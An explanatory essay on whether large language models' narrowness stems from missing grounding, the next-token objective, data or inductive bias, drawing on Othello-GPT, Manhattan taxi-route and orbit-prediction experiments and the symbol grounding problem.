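# Is a large language model's narrowness due to missing grounding or to its training objective?

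## What makes a language model narrow, and what could the cause be?

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, that learns from text to predict more text. Such models answer questions, write software and prove theorems. They also get things wrong that almost any adult gets right, and researchers disagree about why. Some think a language model generalises as far as its training data allow, and falls short only where it lacks information from outside the text, such as what the room looks like or what the person asking really wants. Others think that training on text alone, or training to predict the next word, limits which concepts a system can acquire, however much text there is.

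### How a language model learns

Software first cuts the training text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The network reads a run of tokens and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training compares this forecast with the token that did come next, and adjusts the weights so that the forecast would have been a little better. The quantity that training lowers is the next-token loss. For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, it is

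L = −(1/T) × Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

or, in words, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token, given the tokens before it. Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits. If a model gives the three tokens of a very short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the penalties are 1, 2 and 3 bits and the loss is 2 bits. The writer Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), offers some rough figures for scale, counted per character. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits; one that has picked up only how often letters and spaces occur needs about 5.

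The formula has no term for truth, usefulness, or the world that the text describes. In this phase, a model learns about these things only as far as doing so helps it predict text.

A network that has been through only this phase is a base model. Developers usually then train it on examples of questions with good answers, which changes the data but not the objective. As the blogger Beren (2025) points out in *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience*, the network is still a predictor, but it now predicts what a certain question-answerer would write. Reinforcement learning is a bigger change. The model writes an answer or takes a series of actions, a grader scores the result (for instance, by running a program against tests), and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A correct answer earns the reward even if nobody has written anything like it before.

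Many models also take images. One part of the system converts a picture into internal codes, which the network processes alongside the tokens. The term "LLM" has broadened to include these models. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), uses it sometimes for a text-only system and sometimes for any large model of this family that handles language, code, images or commands to other software. So an argument about what "LLMs" cannot do may concern text-only networks, which few people now use.

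### Three things that "narrow" can mean

Someone who calls a language model narrow may mean that it lacks inputs such as sight, sound and touch. The forum post *LLMs are stuck in Plato’s cave* illustrates the difficulty with its author's attempt to decipher a Korean leaflet at a temple festival without knowing the language. Even that reader was better off than a text-only network, because most of the words presumably referred to things the reader had met in life. The post also lists what models still lack after developers add pictures: sound (for most models), continuous motion, touch, temperature, smell, taste, pain, and the sense of where one's own body is.

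The complaint may instead be that the model lacks concepts, meaning that nothing inside it plays the role that, for example, the idea of a solid object plays in a person. This is a separate claim and much harder to establish. Anyone can check a network's specification for a camera, but to find out whether it has a concept, researchers have to ask it many different questions that call on the concept or look for a matching pattern in its internal activations. A missing sense doesn't settle whether the concept is missing too. The same post mentions a blind friend who plays ice hockey remarkably well.

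Another kind of narrowness is poor transfer, where a model has the knowledge but fails to apply it when a question comes in an unfamiliar form. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measures this by giving models each test question in several wordings. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, the median accuracy of 21 models was 93.8%, but the median share of problems that a model got right in every wording was only 77.8%. The median model solved 64% of the problems it missed in the standard wording when given at least one other wording, so those failures can't come from a lack of arithmetic. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, median accuracy was 2.9%, and no more than 6.5% of the questions were answered correctly in even one wording, which suggests that the models mostly didn't have the facts available.

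An unreliable skill and a missing fact both produce a wrong answer, so telling them apart requires asking the question in more than one wording.

### The claim and its two halves

The optimistic view combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that models generalise as far as their data allow. The second is that any remaining limits come only from missing external context, meaning facts about the situation that the text does not state. A model might generalise very well and still have some failures caused by its training objective. It might also generalise less well than its data allow, while users fix nearly every failure by explaining the task at length.

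Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, describes what looks like evidence against the first half of the claim in the letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. Laboratories that want a model to do well in a niche of finance may have to find or generate data for that niche. To make a model better at using a web browser, they build simulated environments where it repeatedly practises a narrow set of tasks. People generalise more widely from far less text. A defender of the claim can easily reply that the original data did not cover the niche and so did not allow the generalisation.

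The answer "as far as the data allow" is too easy, because it fits every failure. In *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, a forum debate from 2026, one participant makes a similar complaint from the other side, about sceptics who say that models are good only inside their training distribution. If that distribution includes everything anyone has written, plus whatever can be formed by recombining it abstractly, it is hard to name anything outside it. Pointing to the boundary after a failure explains nothing unless someone can predict the failures beforehand. Likewise, "as far as the data allow" explains something only if someone has worked out in advance what the data allow. This is one reason to study small models on artificial data, where the experimenter knows every fact in the training set.

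The same participant states the second half plainly, saying that failures are "very often" the result of the model not having enough context about what is going on and what the user needs. The participant considers Claude, Anthropic's model, the smarter of the two when it has all the relevant information, which it never quite has. Even some answers that look stupid may be good solutions to the wrong task, since the model can tell an expert from a casual reader only by what the user has typed. This is one person's working experience, and it leaves room for causes other than missing context. Another participant points out that finding the right context is a large share of solving a problem, so perhaps the human was solving much of the problem.

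"Absent context" also conflates two situations that call for different remedies. Information can be missing during training, for example because nobody wrote it down. The forum post *The Limit of Language Models*, which argues that text prediction leads in the limit to general intelligence, concedes that most of humanity's tacit knowledge has probably never been written down. Context can also be missing when the model is used. A model may have learned everything in print about database errors and still be unable to explain why a particular database crashed last night, because it doesn't have the log file. Pasting in the file fixes this without changing the weights. van Duijn and colleagues describe a shift in the field towards this second kind of learning, which happens when someone queries the model. It also has limits, since a user can give a text-only model a description of a photograph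 but not the photograph itself.

### Data, objective and inductive bias

If a model lacks a concept, or has one that transfers badly, the data may be at fault. The text may never have contained the information, or it may have contained plenty but not enough to decide between rival explanations. Beren stresses the second possibility. A very large number of hypotheses about human psychology fit the same body of internet text, which has many authors and a lot of noise. Scientists narrow down such hypotheses by running experiments, but a network that learns from a fixed corpus can't run any. Even a perfect reasoner limited to that corpus could end up quite unsure what produced the words.

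The cause may instead be the training objective. Suppose a base model had worked out the answer to a famous unsolved problem. Beren argues that it would still give that answer a very low probability when continuing a sentence that begins "The solution is", because the problem is unsolved in the text people write. Better prediction would, if anything, lower that probability further. A commenter under *The Limit of Language Models* calls such models "a very good solution to the wrong problem" and suggests that different incentives might get more out of the same training data.

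The loss also gives very little weight to some things that matter a great deal to readers. Gwern's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things", where any reader notices the wrong pronoun. Gwern estimates that a model that always chooses "she" here beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character. Gwern argues that a model cannot get these last small reductions in loss without understanding, though their small size could also suggest that the objective barely rewards understanding.

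The remaining possible cause is the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on one solution rather than another when both fit the training data. For example, a network can store a long table of sums or learn a procedure for adding. Both fit a modest training set equally well, but they give different results for sums that aren't in the table. Gwern says that "neural nets are lazy", meaning that they learn memorised fragments and surface cues first, and learn the general procedure only when there are so many examples that memorising them is harder. If so, more data can correct a bad bias, which makes it hard in practice to distinguish a bad bias from a lack of data.

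The design of the network belongs under this heading too. Another commenter under *The Limit of Language Models* observes that there may be things a given architecture cannot do with any setting of its weights. The obvious worry is a network that performs only a limited number of computational steps per token, although it can partly get around this by writing out intermediate steps.

### Telling the causes apart

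Most failures fit all of these explanations. For example, a text-only model may lose track of where the furniture is in a described room. Written text may rarely describe layouts in enough detail. The next-token loss may reward a plausible sentence about a sofa nearly as much as a correct one. Or the network may lack some readiness for spatial relations that people evolved to have. Changing the data, the loss or the network one at a time might show which explanation is right, but collecting more examples of the error will not.

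An experimenter can change the training data and keep the objective the same. One network trains on text, and an otherwise identical network trains on text and images. Both learn by predicting tokens, and both then answer the same written questions. If only the second network answers questions about furniture correctly, the text lacked something that the images supplied. This result is convincing only if the two networks had similar amounts of training and relevant text, since otherwise the second may have done better because it had more of either.

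Or the experimenter can change the objective and keep the data, by training a second network on the same corpus with a task other than next-token prediction. If the failure disappears, the corpus contained the information, but the first network had not learned it from next-token prediction. Reinforcement learning doesn't isolate the objective as cleanly. Beren describes it as predictive learning on changing data, because the model's own graded attempts become its new training material. An improvement after reinforcement learning could therefore come from the reward or from the new data, and telling them apart requires another control.

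The third option is to leave the weights unchanged and supply the missing context in the prompt. If the model then succeeds, it already had the needed skill, unless the prompt gave away the answer. Beren suspects that getting buried knowledge out of a model may take a prompt so informative that its writer has almost derived the answer already. A fair test supplies the facts of the situation and lets the model work out the answer.

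This scheme has no separate intervention for inductive bias. We can suspect it when a failure survives all three changes, or when two networks with different architectures behave differently after training on the same data and objective. The first is weak evidence, because nobody can try every possible dataset. Different failures may also have different causes. For example, the furniture failure may come from the data, and a wrong sum from inductive bias.

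### From GPT-3 to the present

The debate in its current form began with GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. It had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as its predecessor, and could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt even though it was trained only to predict web text. Gwern took this as support for the scaling hypothesis, which holds that ever larger networks, given enough varied data, develop more sophisticated behaviour simply because that is the easiest way to do well on all of the data. Gwern attributed some of GPT-3's weaknesses to training on a "single impoverished modality", but also acknowledged that the amount of text needed might be more than exists, or that the network might keep learning surface facts without ever learning to reason. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern judged that the hypothesis had held up.

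In June 2022, the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated the question on Aaronson's blog, in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. Pinker's case against GPT-3 draws on all three causes without separating them. One criticism concerns the objective. GPT-3 extrapolates text, he wrote, whereas people use language to express and perceive intentions, which the program was not set up to take in or give out. Another concerns the data. GPT-3 learned without the social and perceptual setting that children need (hearing children of deaf parents do not pick up speech from radio and television). It also required half a trillion words, or some 10,000 years of continuous speech, while a child gets pretty good in three years. The gap is so wide that it probably reflects something about the learner, though the child's richer surroundings must account for part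 of it.

Aaronson replied that by the end of the decade people would know far more about whether larger and modified models formed effective representations of the outside world, learned to reject absurd premises, or produced original mathematical proofs. Such proofs have since appeared, and *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem and a formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in the proof checker Lean. These results don't vindicate text prediction alone, because the leading models had long since stopped being pure text predictors.

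*The Limit of Language Models* stated the strong claim in its boldest form, that predicting human text well enough requires superhuman general intelligence. It also cautioned that human writing may be consistent with other possible universes besides ours, and that the facts that would identify ours may be the ones nobody wrote down. (Whether text can determine what words refer to at all is the older symbol grounding problem.) By August 2025, Beren thought most people had quietly dropped the strong claim because recent breakthroughs had come from reinforcement learning. He also thought the question of whether prediction produces superintelligence was badly posed unless it specified a dataset. Learning to predict a corpus full of superintelligent behaviour could well produce superintelligence, but the web is not such a corpus.

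As of late 2026, developers train the leading models on images as well as text and then put them through reinforcement learning. Models trained only to predict text are now used mainly in research, where they are valuable because they show what can be learned from text by itself. Their failures are a poor guide to what current products get wrong. Likewise, when a current product succeeds at a task, that is weak evidence that a model could learn to do it from text alone.

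Kelly and colleagues show narrowness in current models with an exam of 544 prompts that people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

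The exam was designed to collect weak spots. A seed question qualified only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores do not estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. The 73% is a share of errors, so it depends partly on how many of the prompts involve pictures. Still, missing inputs alone cannot easily explain the pattern, because these models take images and most of their mistakes are about images. Missing concepts also seem an unlikely explanation, because the top five models all reached 100% on the looser measure, which requires only one success per family. Extra reasoning before answering helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. This could be because visual detail is lost before the reasoning starts, or because details such as the number of steaming mugs seldom mattered in training.

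## Does predicting text well force a model to learn what the text describes?

The case for answering yes starts with the loss. Suppose that in a body of weather reports, the token after "Tomorrow we expect" is "rain" three times in four and "snow" once in four. A model that gives each word a probability of 1/2 pays 1 bit per prediction. A model that gives them 3/4 and 1/4 pays 0.81 bits on average, and no other choice does better. Those 0.81 bits are the entropy of the next token, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true odds. The other 0.19 bits are the divergence, the price of using the wrong odds. With p for the true probabilities and q for the model's, the same split holds for any text:

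−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log (p/q)

expected loss = entropy + divergence

The entropy depends only on the text, so training can't change it. Training can lower only the divergence, which is never negative and reaches zero only when q equals p for everything that can occur in the text.

This extends from single tokens to whole documents, because the probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Cao and Vempala (2025) point out in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that, if computation is no obstacle, getting every next token right amounts to getting whole documents right. Learning any regularity in the text therefore lowers the loss, whether it is a spelling rule or the fact that dropped glasses break. A model that has not learned that dropped glasses break gives too much probability to stories in which they bounce, which adds to the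 divergence.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a well-known illustration in a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). In his example, a model reads a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective announces the culprit's name, which the model has to predict. Working out who did it helps the model far more than knowing which names are common in novels. Sutskever called text "a projection of the world" and argued that a network that compresses text very well ends up with some representation of the process that produced it.

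As with Gwern's mistaken pronoun, solving the case reduces the loss only slightly. If the novel has eight equally likely suspects, identifying the culprit saves 3 bits, or 0.00003 bits per token over a book of 100,000 tokens. The same skill may help predict other texts, such as court reports and everyday arguments about who did something, so the total saving could be larger. But the argument describes a model at the minimum of the loss, and every real training run stops above it.

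### Two predictors with the same loss

A more serious gap arises because the formula multiplies each term by p. A situation that never occurs in the training text has p = 0, so the model's predictions there don't affect the loss.

A hypothetical town has four junctions, at the corners of a square block, and four streets joining them. Its only text is driving directions, and its drivers always go east or west before north or south. This gives twelve possible trips with one route each. For example, the route from the northwest corner to the southeast corner is "east, south".

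One predictor stores the drivers' habit and a map of the four streets, and works out each route from them. Another stores a list of the twelve routes. Given a start and a destination, both assign probability 1 to every turn in the text, so both have zero loss on the turns and further training on this text can't favor either one. If the council then closes the northern street and someone deletes it from the map, the map-based predictor finds the route "south, east", but the list still has only "east, south" for that trip. If a driver has already gone south to avoid the barrier, the list has no route for that trip that starts by going south, while the map-based predictor continues from the driver's new position.

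A map takes less memory than a list of routes. The saving is small for four streets and twelve routes, but it grows quickly. A street network with 4,580 junctions, about the number in Manhattan, has nearly 21 million pairs of start and destination. But a network could also save memory without learning the map, by using a rule that mentions no streets: go east or west until level with the destination, then north or south. In the small town, this rule reproduces all twelve routes and also works for the driver who has already gone south. It would still send the next driver towards the barrier, because the rule doesn't represent streets and so a blocked one can't be deleted from it.

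So the loss alone does not determine whether a model learns the map, the list or the rule. That also depends on the learner's inductive bias. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) connects this to the no-free-lunch theorem, which says, loosely, that if any function could have generated the data, no learning algorithm beats any other on average. An algorithm that extrapolates well does so because it tends to settle on functions that happen to be right for its subject. Whether prediction leads to a map is therefore an empirical question about particular learners, and researchers have studied it mostly in small worlds where they know the true map.

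### A network that learned legal Othello moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 grid. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change to the player's colour. A player has to know the discs' current colours to tell which moves are legal, but a written record of the game gives only the squares where players moved.

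In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million such records, made by choosing legal moves at random. The network, Othello-GPT, received the moves as arbitrary tokens, one for each of the 60 playable squares, with no information about the board or the rules. On new games its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the game tree.

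Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the network's activations. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, while similar probes on an untrained network were wrong on about 26%. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so they also edited the activations until the probe read a different colour for one square, and let the network finish its calculation. Judged against the altered board, its predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if they had not responded to the change. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59, which would not happen if the network had only learned which moves tend to follow which.

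Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network's representation of the board was simpler than it had seemed. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were about 75% accurate at classifying squares as black, white or empty. They were 99.6% accurate at classifying squares as empty, "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Adding a single direction to the activations was then enough to flip or erase a disc in the network's internal board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models of different designs and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy without giving their method labelled boards.

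Nanda and Wattenberg's team noticed that from about the thirtieth move onwards, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer of the network than the correct board did. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so cruder cues than the full board may be enough to find them. Later researchers who analysed the network found that it works out the state of the board with many separate rules, each tied to a few squares. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and when it is wrong, later layers usually correct it. The researchers couldn't rule out a more compact procedure alongside the rules, but their best guess was that there wasn't one.

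The patchwork may have as much to do with the network's design as with its training objective. A programmer would update the board move by move, but Nanda and colleagues point out that a network of this kind would need one layer per move to do that. A game can have up to 60 moves, and Othello-GPT has eight layers.

A network can also have an internal board without relying on it in a new task. Vafa and colleagues took networks trained on Othello moves and trained them a little further on tiny datasets that gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1. A network that generalises by the board should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and across many such datasets it should treat different boards differently. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, and a transformer without the initial training on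 Othello moves scored 0.71. For telling different boards apart, the trained transformer scored 0.62 and the other scored 0.84. Training on Othello moves made the four other architectures they tried better at treating identical boards alike, but it also made them worse at telling different boards apart.

The networks tended to confuse boards that have the same set of legal next moves. When the researchers trained one to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the right one. This is what one would expect from training a model only to predict the next token. The probe results and these results can both be right, because the probes learned to extract the board from millions of games, whereas the new tasks supplied 100 examples each.

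Othello is also a favourable case for text prediction. In The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, Benjamin Spiegel observes that the game is symbolic, so its moves determine the whole state of the board, and nobody has shown that descriptions of the physical world determine its state in the same way.

### Taxi routes with and without detours

Othello-GPT did very well at predicting legal next moves, but this is a weak test. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

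The same paper proves that if a world has a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, a model whose next-token predictions are exactly right after every valid sequence has completely recovered those rules. It uses Connect-4 to show that almost exactly right predictions guarantee much less, and therefore compares longer continuations. Two routes should allow the same continuations if they lead to the same junction with the same destination still ahead, and different ones if they lead to different places.

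They applied this to a real version of the town example. They generated routes, written as lists of compass directions, from the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan. They trained one network on shortest routes, one on shortest routes after randomly perturbing the street lengths, and one on random walks. All three networks chose valid turns nearly 100% of the time, and a probe could read the current junction from their activations in more than 90% of cases. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of the start and destination pairs that were not in its training data, so it had certainly learned more than a list of routes.

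It had not learned the map either. For two routes to the same place, it rarely predicted the same possible continuations, scoring 0.10 out of 1. The researchers then replaced some of the networks' turns with random valid ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination, and counted how many of the finished routes were valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
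|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with perturbed street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

All three networks learned by next-token prediction, so the objective can't explain the difference between the rows. The random-walk network had the most data, 4.7 billion tokens against 120 million for the shortest routes. But the network in the middle row was much larger than the one above it and had about fourteen times as much data, 1.7 billion tokens, and it handled detours slightly worse, so more routes of the same sort did not help. Random walks include turns that a sensible driver would never take but that a driver who has just been forced off course is likely to need.

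Even the random-walk network had not fully learned Manhattan's street layout. It scored only 0.50 on whether it treated two routes to the same place alike. When the researchers drew the map implied by its routes, streets ran in impossible directions and passed over one another. Occasional errors don't fully explain these flaws, because true routes with errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

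Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello, using two networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random games and the other on only about 140,000 championship games. When Vafa's team forced unexpected moves on the networks, the one trained on random games continued almost perfectly and the one trained on championship games failed at once. The championship games were both fewer and less varied, so this comparison can't separate the effects of quantity and variety.

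They also tested ordinary language models on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the answer. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored 0.21 for consistency. GPT-4 was trained further after next-token prediction, so this result is less direct evidence of what text prediction teaches.

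### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² (the share of variation that a prediction accounts for) above 0.9999 out of a possible 1. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, which he described as ellipses, but Isaac Newton explained them with a law of force that applies to much else. The researchers wanted to know whether the network had only learned to predict orbits, as Kepler could, or had also learned something like Newton's law.

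The researchers trained the network a little further to output the force on a planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system. It predicted the force at the remaining points poorly. In a larger version of the experiment with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program that searches for formulas to find the law implied by the network's predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure found the correct law every time when applied to a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search was not at fault.

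This result is not clearly a failure, because it is unclear what the data should have taught the model. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny. Without it, every planet follows an exact ellipse, so in this simulation a predictor that continues ellipses gets the same positions as one that calculates forces.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that a network's design can determine whether it learns what the data describe. The earlier study had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training, neighbouring positions were as unrelated to the network as distant ones. The network never fully learned their order, and without accurate distances it could hardly have worked out a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues first replaced the tokens with plain coordinates, training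 their networks to minimise the squared error of the predicted position and adding some noise to the inputs so that small mistakes would not build up.

Then they varied how many past positions the network could see. With 100 positions, simple probes read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, it was the other way round: about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. The reason is in the equation of motion. For a short time step,

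next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

so two positions are enough for anyone who can work out the acceleration, which in this setting is the same thing as the force. A network that sees just two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long arc and has little choice but to calculate the acceleration.

The two networks had the same data and objective but learned different physics. The network that saw 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, because a long arc averages out noise. An engineer choosing between the two by prediction error would have picked the Keplerian network. However, Liu and colleagues used a simpler simulation than the earlier study and tested for forces only with probes. They did not check whether the two-position network could use force information in a new task, which the earlier network had failed to do.

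### Broader data and a guarantee

A defender of text prediction can fairly object that these networks were trained on unusually uniform data, since they saw only Manhattan taxi routes. Ordinary text about a city includes street addresses, complaints about roadworks and tourists' accounts of getting lost, so a shortcut that works for one kind of text will often fail on another. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) makes the related point that text full of actions and their consequences can implicitly teach a model how environments change, even though next-token prediction was not designed for this. In the town example, the list of routes would have a higher loss than the map if the training text included even a few reports of detours.

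The taxi results support this reply, and so do those of Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*. They trained transformers on sequences of actions from random walks through five planning problems, without showing the networks the state of the world. From the trained networks they could extract rules for what each action requires and changes, and an ordinary planning program could use these rules to reach new goals from new starting points. But the training data also included impossible actions, marked as such, and text seldom lists what could not have happened next. The network's design mattered here too, since standard transformers failed on sequences longer than those in training, while a version whose attention favours the most recent relevant action succeeded.

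Cao and Vempala offer a more general defence, a theorem about tests that take a piece of text and the k tokens that follow it, and output yes or no. For example, a test might flag any mistake in the next k tokens of a calculation. A test's advantage is the difference between the rates at which it flags the model's continuations and the real ones, averaged over starting points in real documents. If the real documents contain no mistakes and 5% of the model's continuations contain one, that test's advantage is 0.05.

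According to the theorem, minimising the next-token loss is enough to produce a model against which no test up to a chosen size has an advantage above a chosen limit ε. The network has to be large, but its size grows only polynomially with k, the size of the tests and 1/ε, and does not depend on document length. The procedure is to train networks of increasing size until the loss stops falling by more than ε²/4k per token. If the starting size is chosen at random, trying two sizes is enough at least 90% of the time.

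The proof turns any successful test into an improvement of the model. Suppose a test has advantage α. We can multiply the probability of every continuation the test flags by e^(−α), then rescale the probabilities so that they again add up to 1. Cao and Vempala show that this lowers the loss by at least α²/4k per token, using natural logarithms. With k = 10 and α = 0.1, the loss falls by at least 0.00025 per token. A slightly larger network could carry out both the test and the correction. So if no slightly larger network achieves such a gain, no such test exists. The argument doesn't require anyone to know what the tests are, so the result covers grammar, arithmetic and anything else that a small enough program can check.

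This result addresses the worry that a model trained one token at a time must become incoherent over longer stretches, but it doesn't solve the problem of the closed street. The advantage is an average over starting points in documents from the training distribution, so a situation that never occurs there has no weight, just as it has none in the loss. In the town example, the list of routes passes every possible test. A network that saw only shortest routes could likewise satisfy the theorem and still give wrong directions after one wrong turn.

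The theorem also applies only to recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. It assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a given size, which ordinary training does not guarantee. The model may also need a lot of time to run, because the bound on its running time grows exponentially with k. Cao and Vempala give an example of how limited computation can make a model fail. A program can easily write true sentences of the form "The prime factors of 49990139543 are …" by picking the primes first and multiplying them. A model that reads the sentence from left to right has to factor the number to predict the primes, and for large enough numbers it will fail, however many such sentences it has seen.

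### What the data allow

The random-walk network learned most of its city's street map, but the map it ended up with was one that no city could have. Its training routes contained 4.7 billion tokens for 9,846 streets, or nearly half a million tokens per street, and a patient person could have drawn the correct map from them by hand. This result contradicts the claim that models generalise as far as their data allow, if that claim is taken literally to mean that a model learns whatever its data are sufficient to determine.

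The orbits are a different case because a model can predict simulated ellipses with or without calculating forces. The network that learned ellipses had found one of the solutions its data allowed, and changing its design led it to another.

A more defensible version of the claim is that a model generalises as far as its data allow, given its inductive bias. This fits all of these experiments, but it implies that the remaining narrowness is partly due to that bias, so supplying missing context will not always fix it. The claim also becomes empty again unless someone can specify the bias beforehand. Liu and colleagues could do so for planets, choosing two positions because they already knew that the equation of motion needs only two, but nobody has such an equation for most of what people write about.

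These results do not rule out the training objective as a cause of narrowness either. The network trained on random walks handled most detours, so a model can learn something close to a map through next-token prediction. But the objective gave the network trained on shortest routes no incentive to learn a map, because a map would not have improved its predictions on those routes. All of these worlds are also easier to learn than ours, because their sequences contain enough information to work out the streets, the board or the shape of the orbit. If ordinary text lacks the information that would connect its words to particular things in the world, no inductive bias can extract it.

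## What meaning can no learner recover from text alone?

A network could learn the street plan of Manhattan perfectly from taxi routes, but nothing in the routes would tie the plan to New York rather than to an identical city on another planet. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this general difficulty the symbol grounding problem. He asked how a system's symbols could have meaning in their own right, instead of meaning that is "just parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024).

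### A dictionary and an octopus

Harnad imagines a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Looking up one string of shapes leads only to other strings, and eventually back to the first. As Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the learner can find out which shapes follow which, but never what they stand for.

People can use dictionaries because they already know what some of the words mean. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) starts from this fact and examines how small that initial vocabulary could be. Someone who knows horses and stripes by sight can learn what a zebra is from a definition. So even if Harnad is right, a system doesn't need direct experience of everything it has words for.

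Harnad criticized symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and proposed combining them with neural networks to solve the problem. A language model is already a neural network. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and tokens that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the vectors are less arbitrary than symbols. But a text-only model learns these vectors entirely from how words occur with other words, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this raises the same problem in a new form.

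In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on form (the observable words) cannot learn meaning, even in principle. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that by "meaning" they mean the relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate with them.

In Bender and Koller's best-known thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It can't see the islands and knows no English, but it is good at finding patterns, and after a while it can predict what one person will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. Small talk goes well, because the octopus has seen a lot of it. One day, the person at the other end reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon with only some sticks.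 The octopus has never connected the words "bear" or "stick" with actual bears or sticks, so they conclude that it can't give useful help.

The octopus in the bear story lacks both experience of bears and text about them. It has read very little, only the messages of two people who had never needed to discuss bears. If the cable had carried every survival manual in print, the octopus might have sent excellent advice, so its failure could be due to an ordinary gap in the data. To show that text leaves out something that more text can't supply, we need a case where a learner would still fail however much it read.

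### Colour words that fit the wrong colours

Suppose a language has six colour words, and all anyone writes about colour is which colours are neighbours and which are opposites. The neighbours form a circle that runs from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. Red is opposite green, orange is opposite blue, and yellow is opposite purple.

If every word moves one place along the circle, so that "red" stands for orange, "orange" for yellow, and finally "purple" for red, every sentence is still true. There are six such rotations, counting the one that changes nothing, and six more that reverse the circle's order. Twelve ways of matching words to colours therefore fit the text equally well, and more text of this kind will never reduce the number. Seeing one tomato that someone calls red reduces it to two, and then seeing a lemon that someone calls yellow reduces it to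 one.

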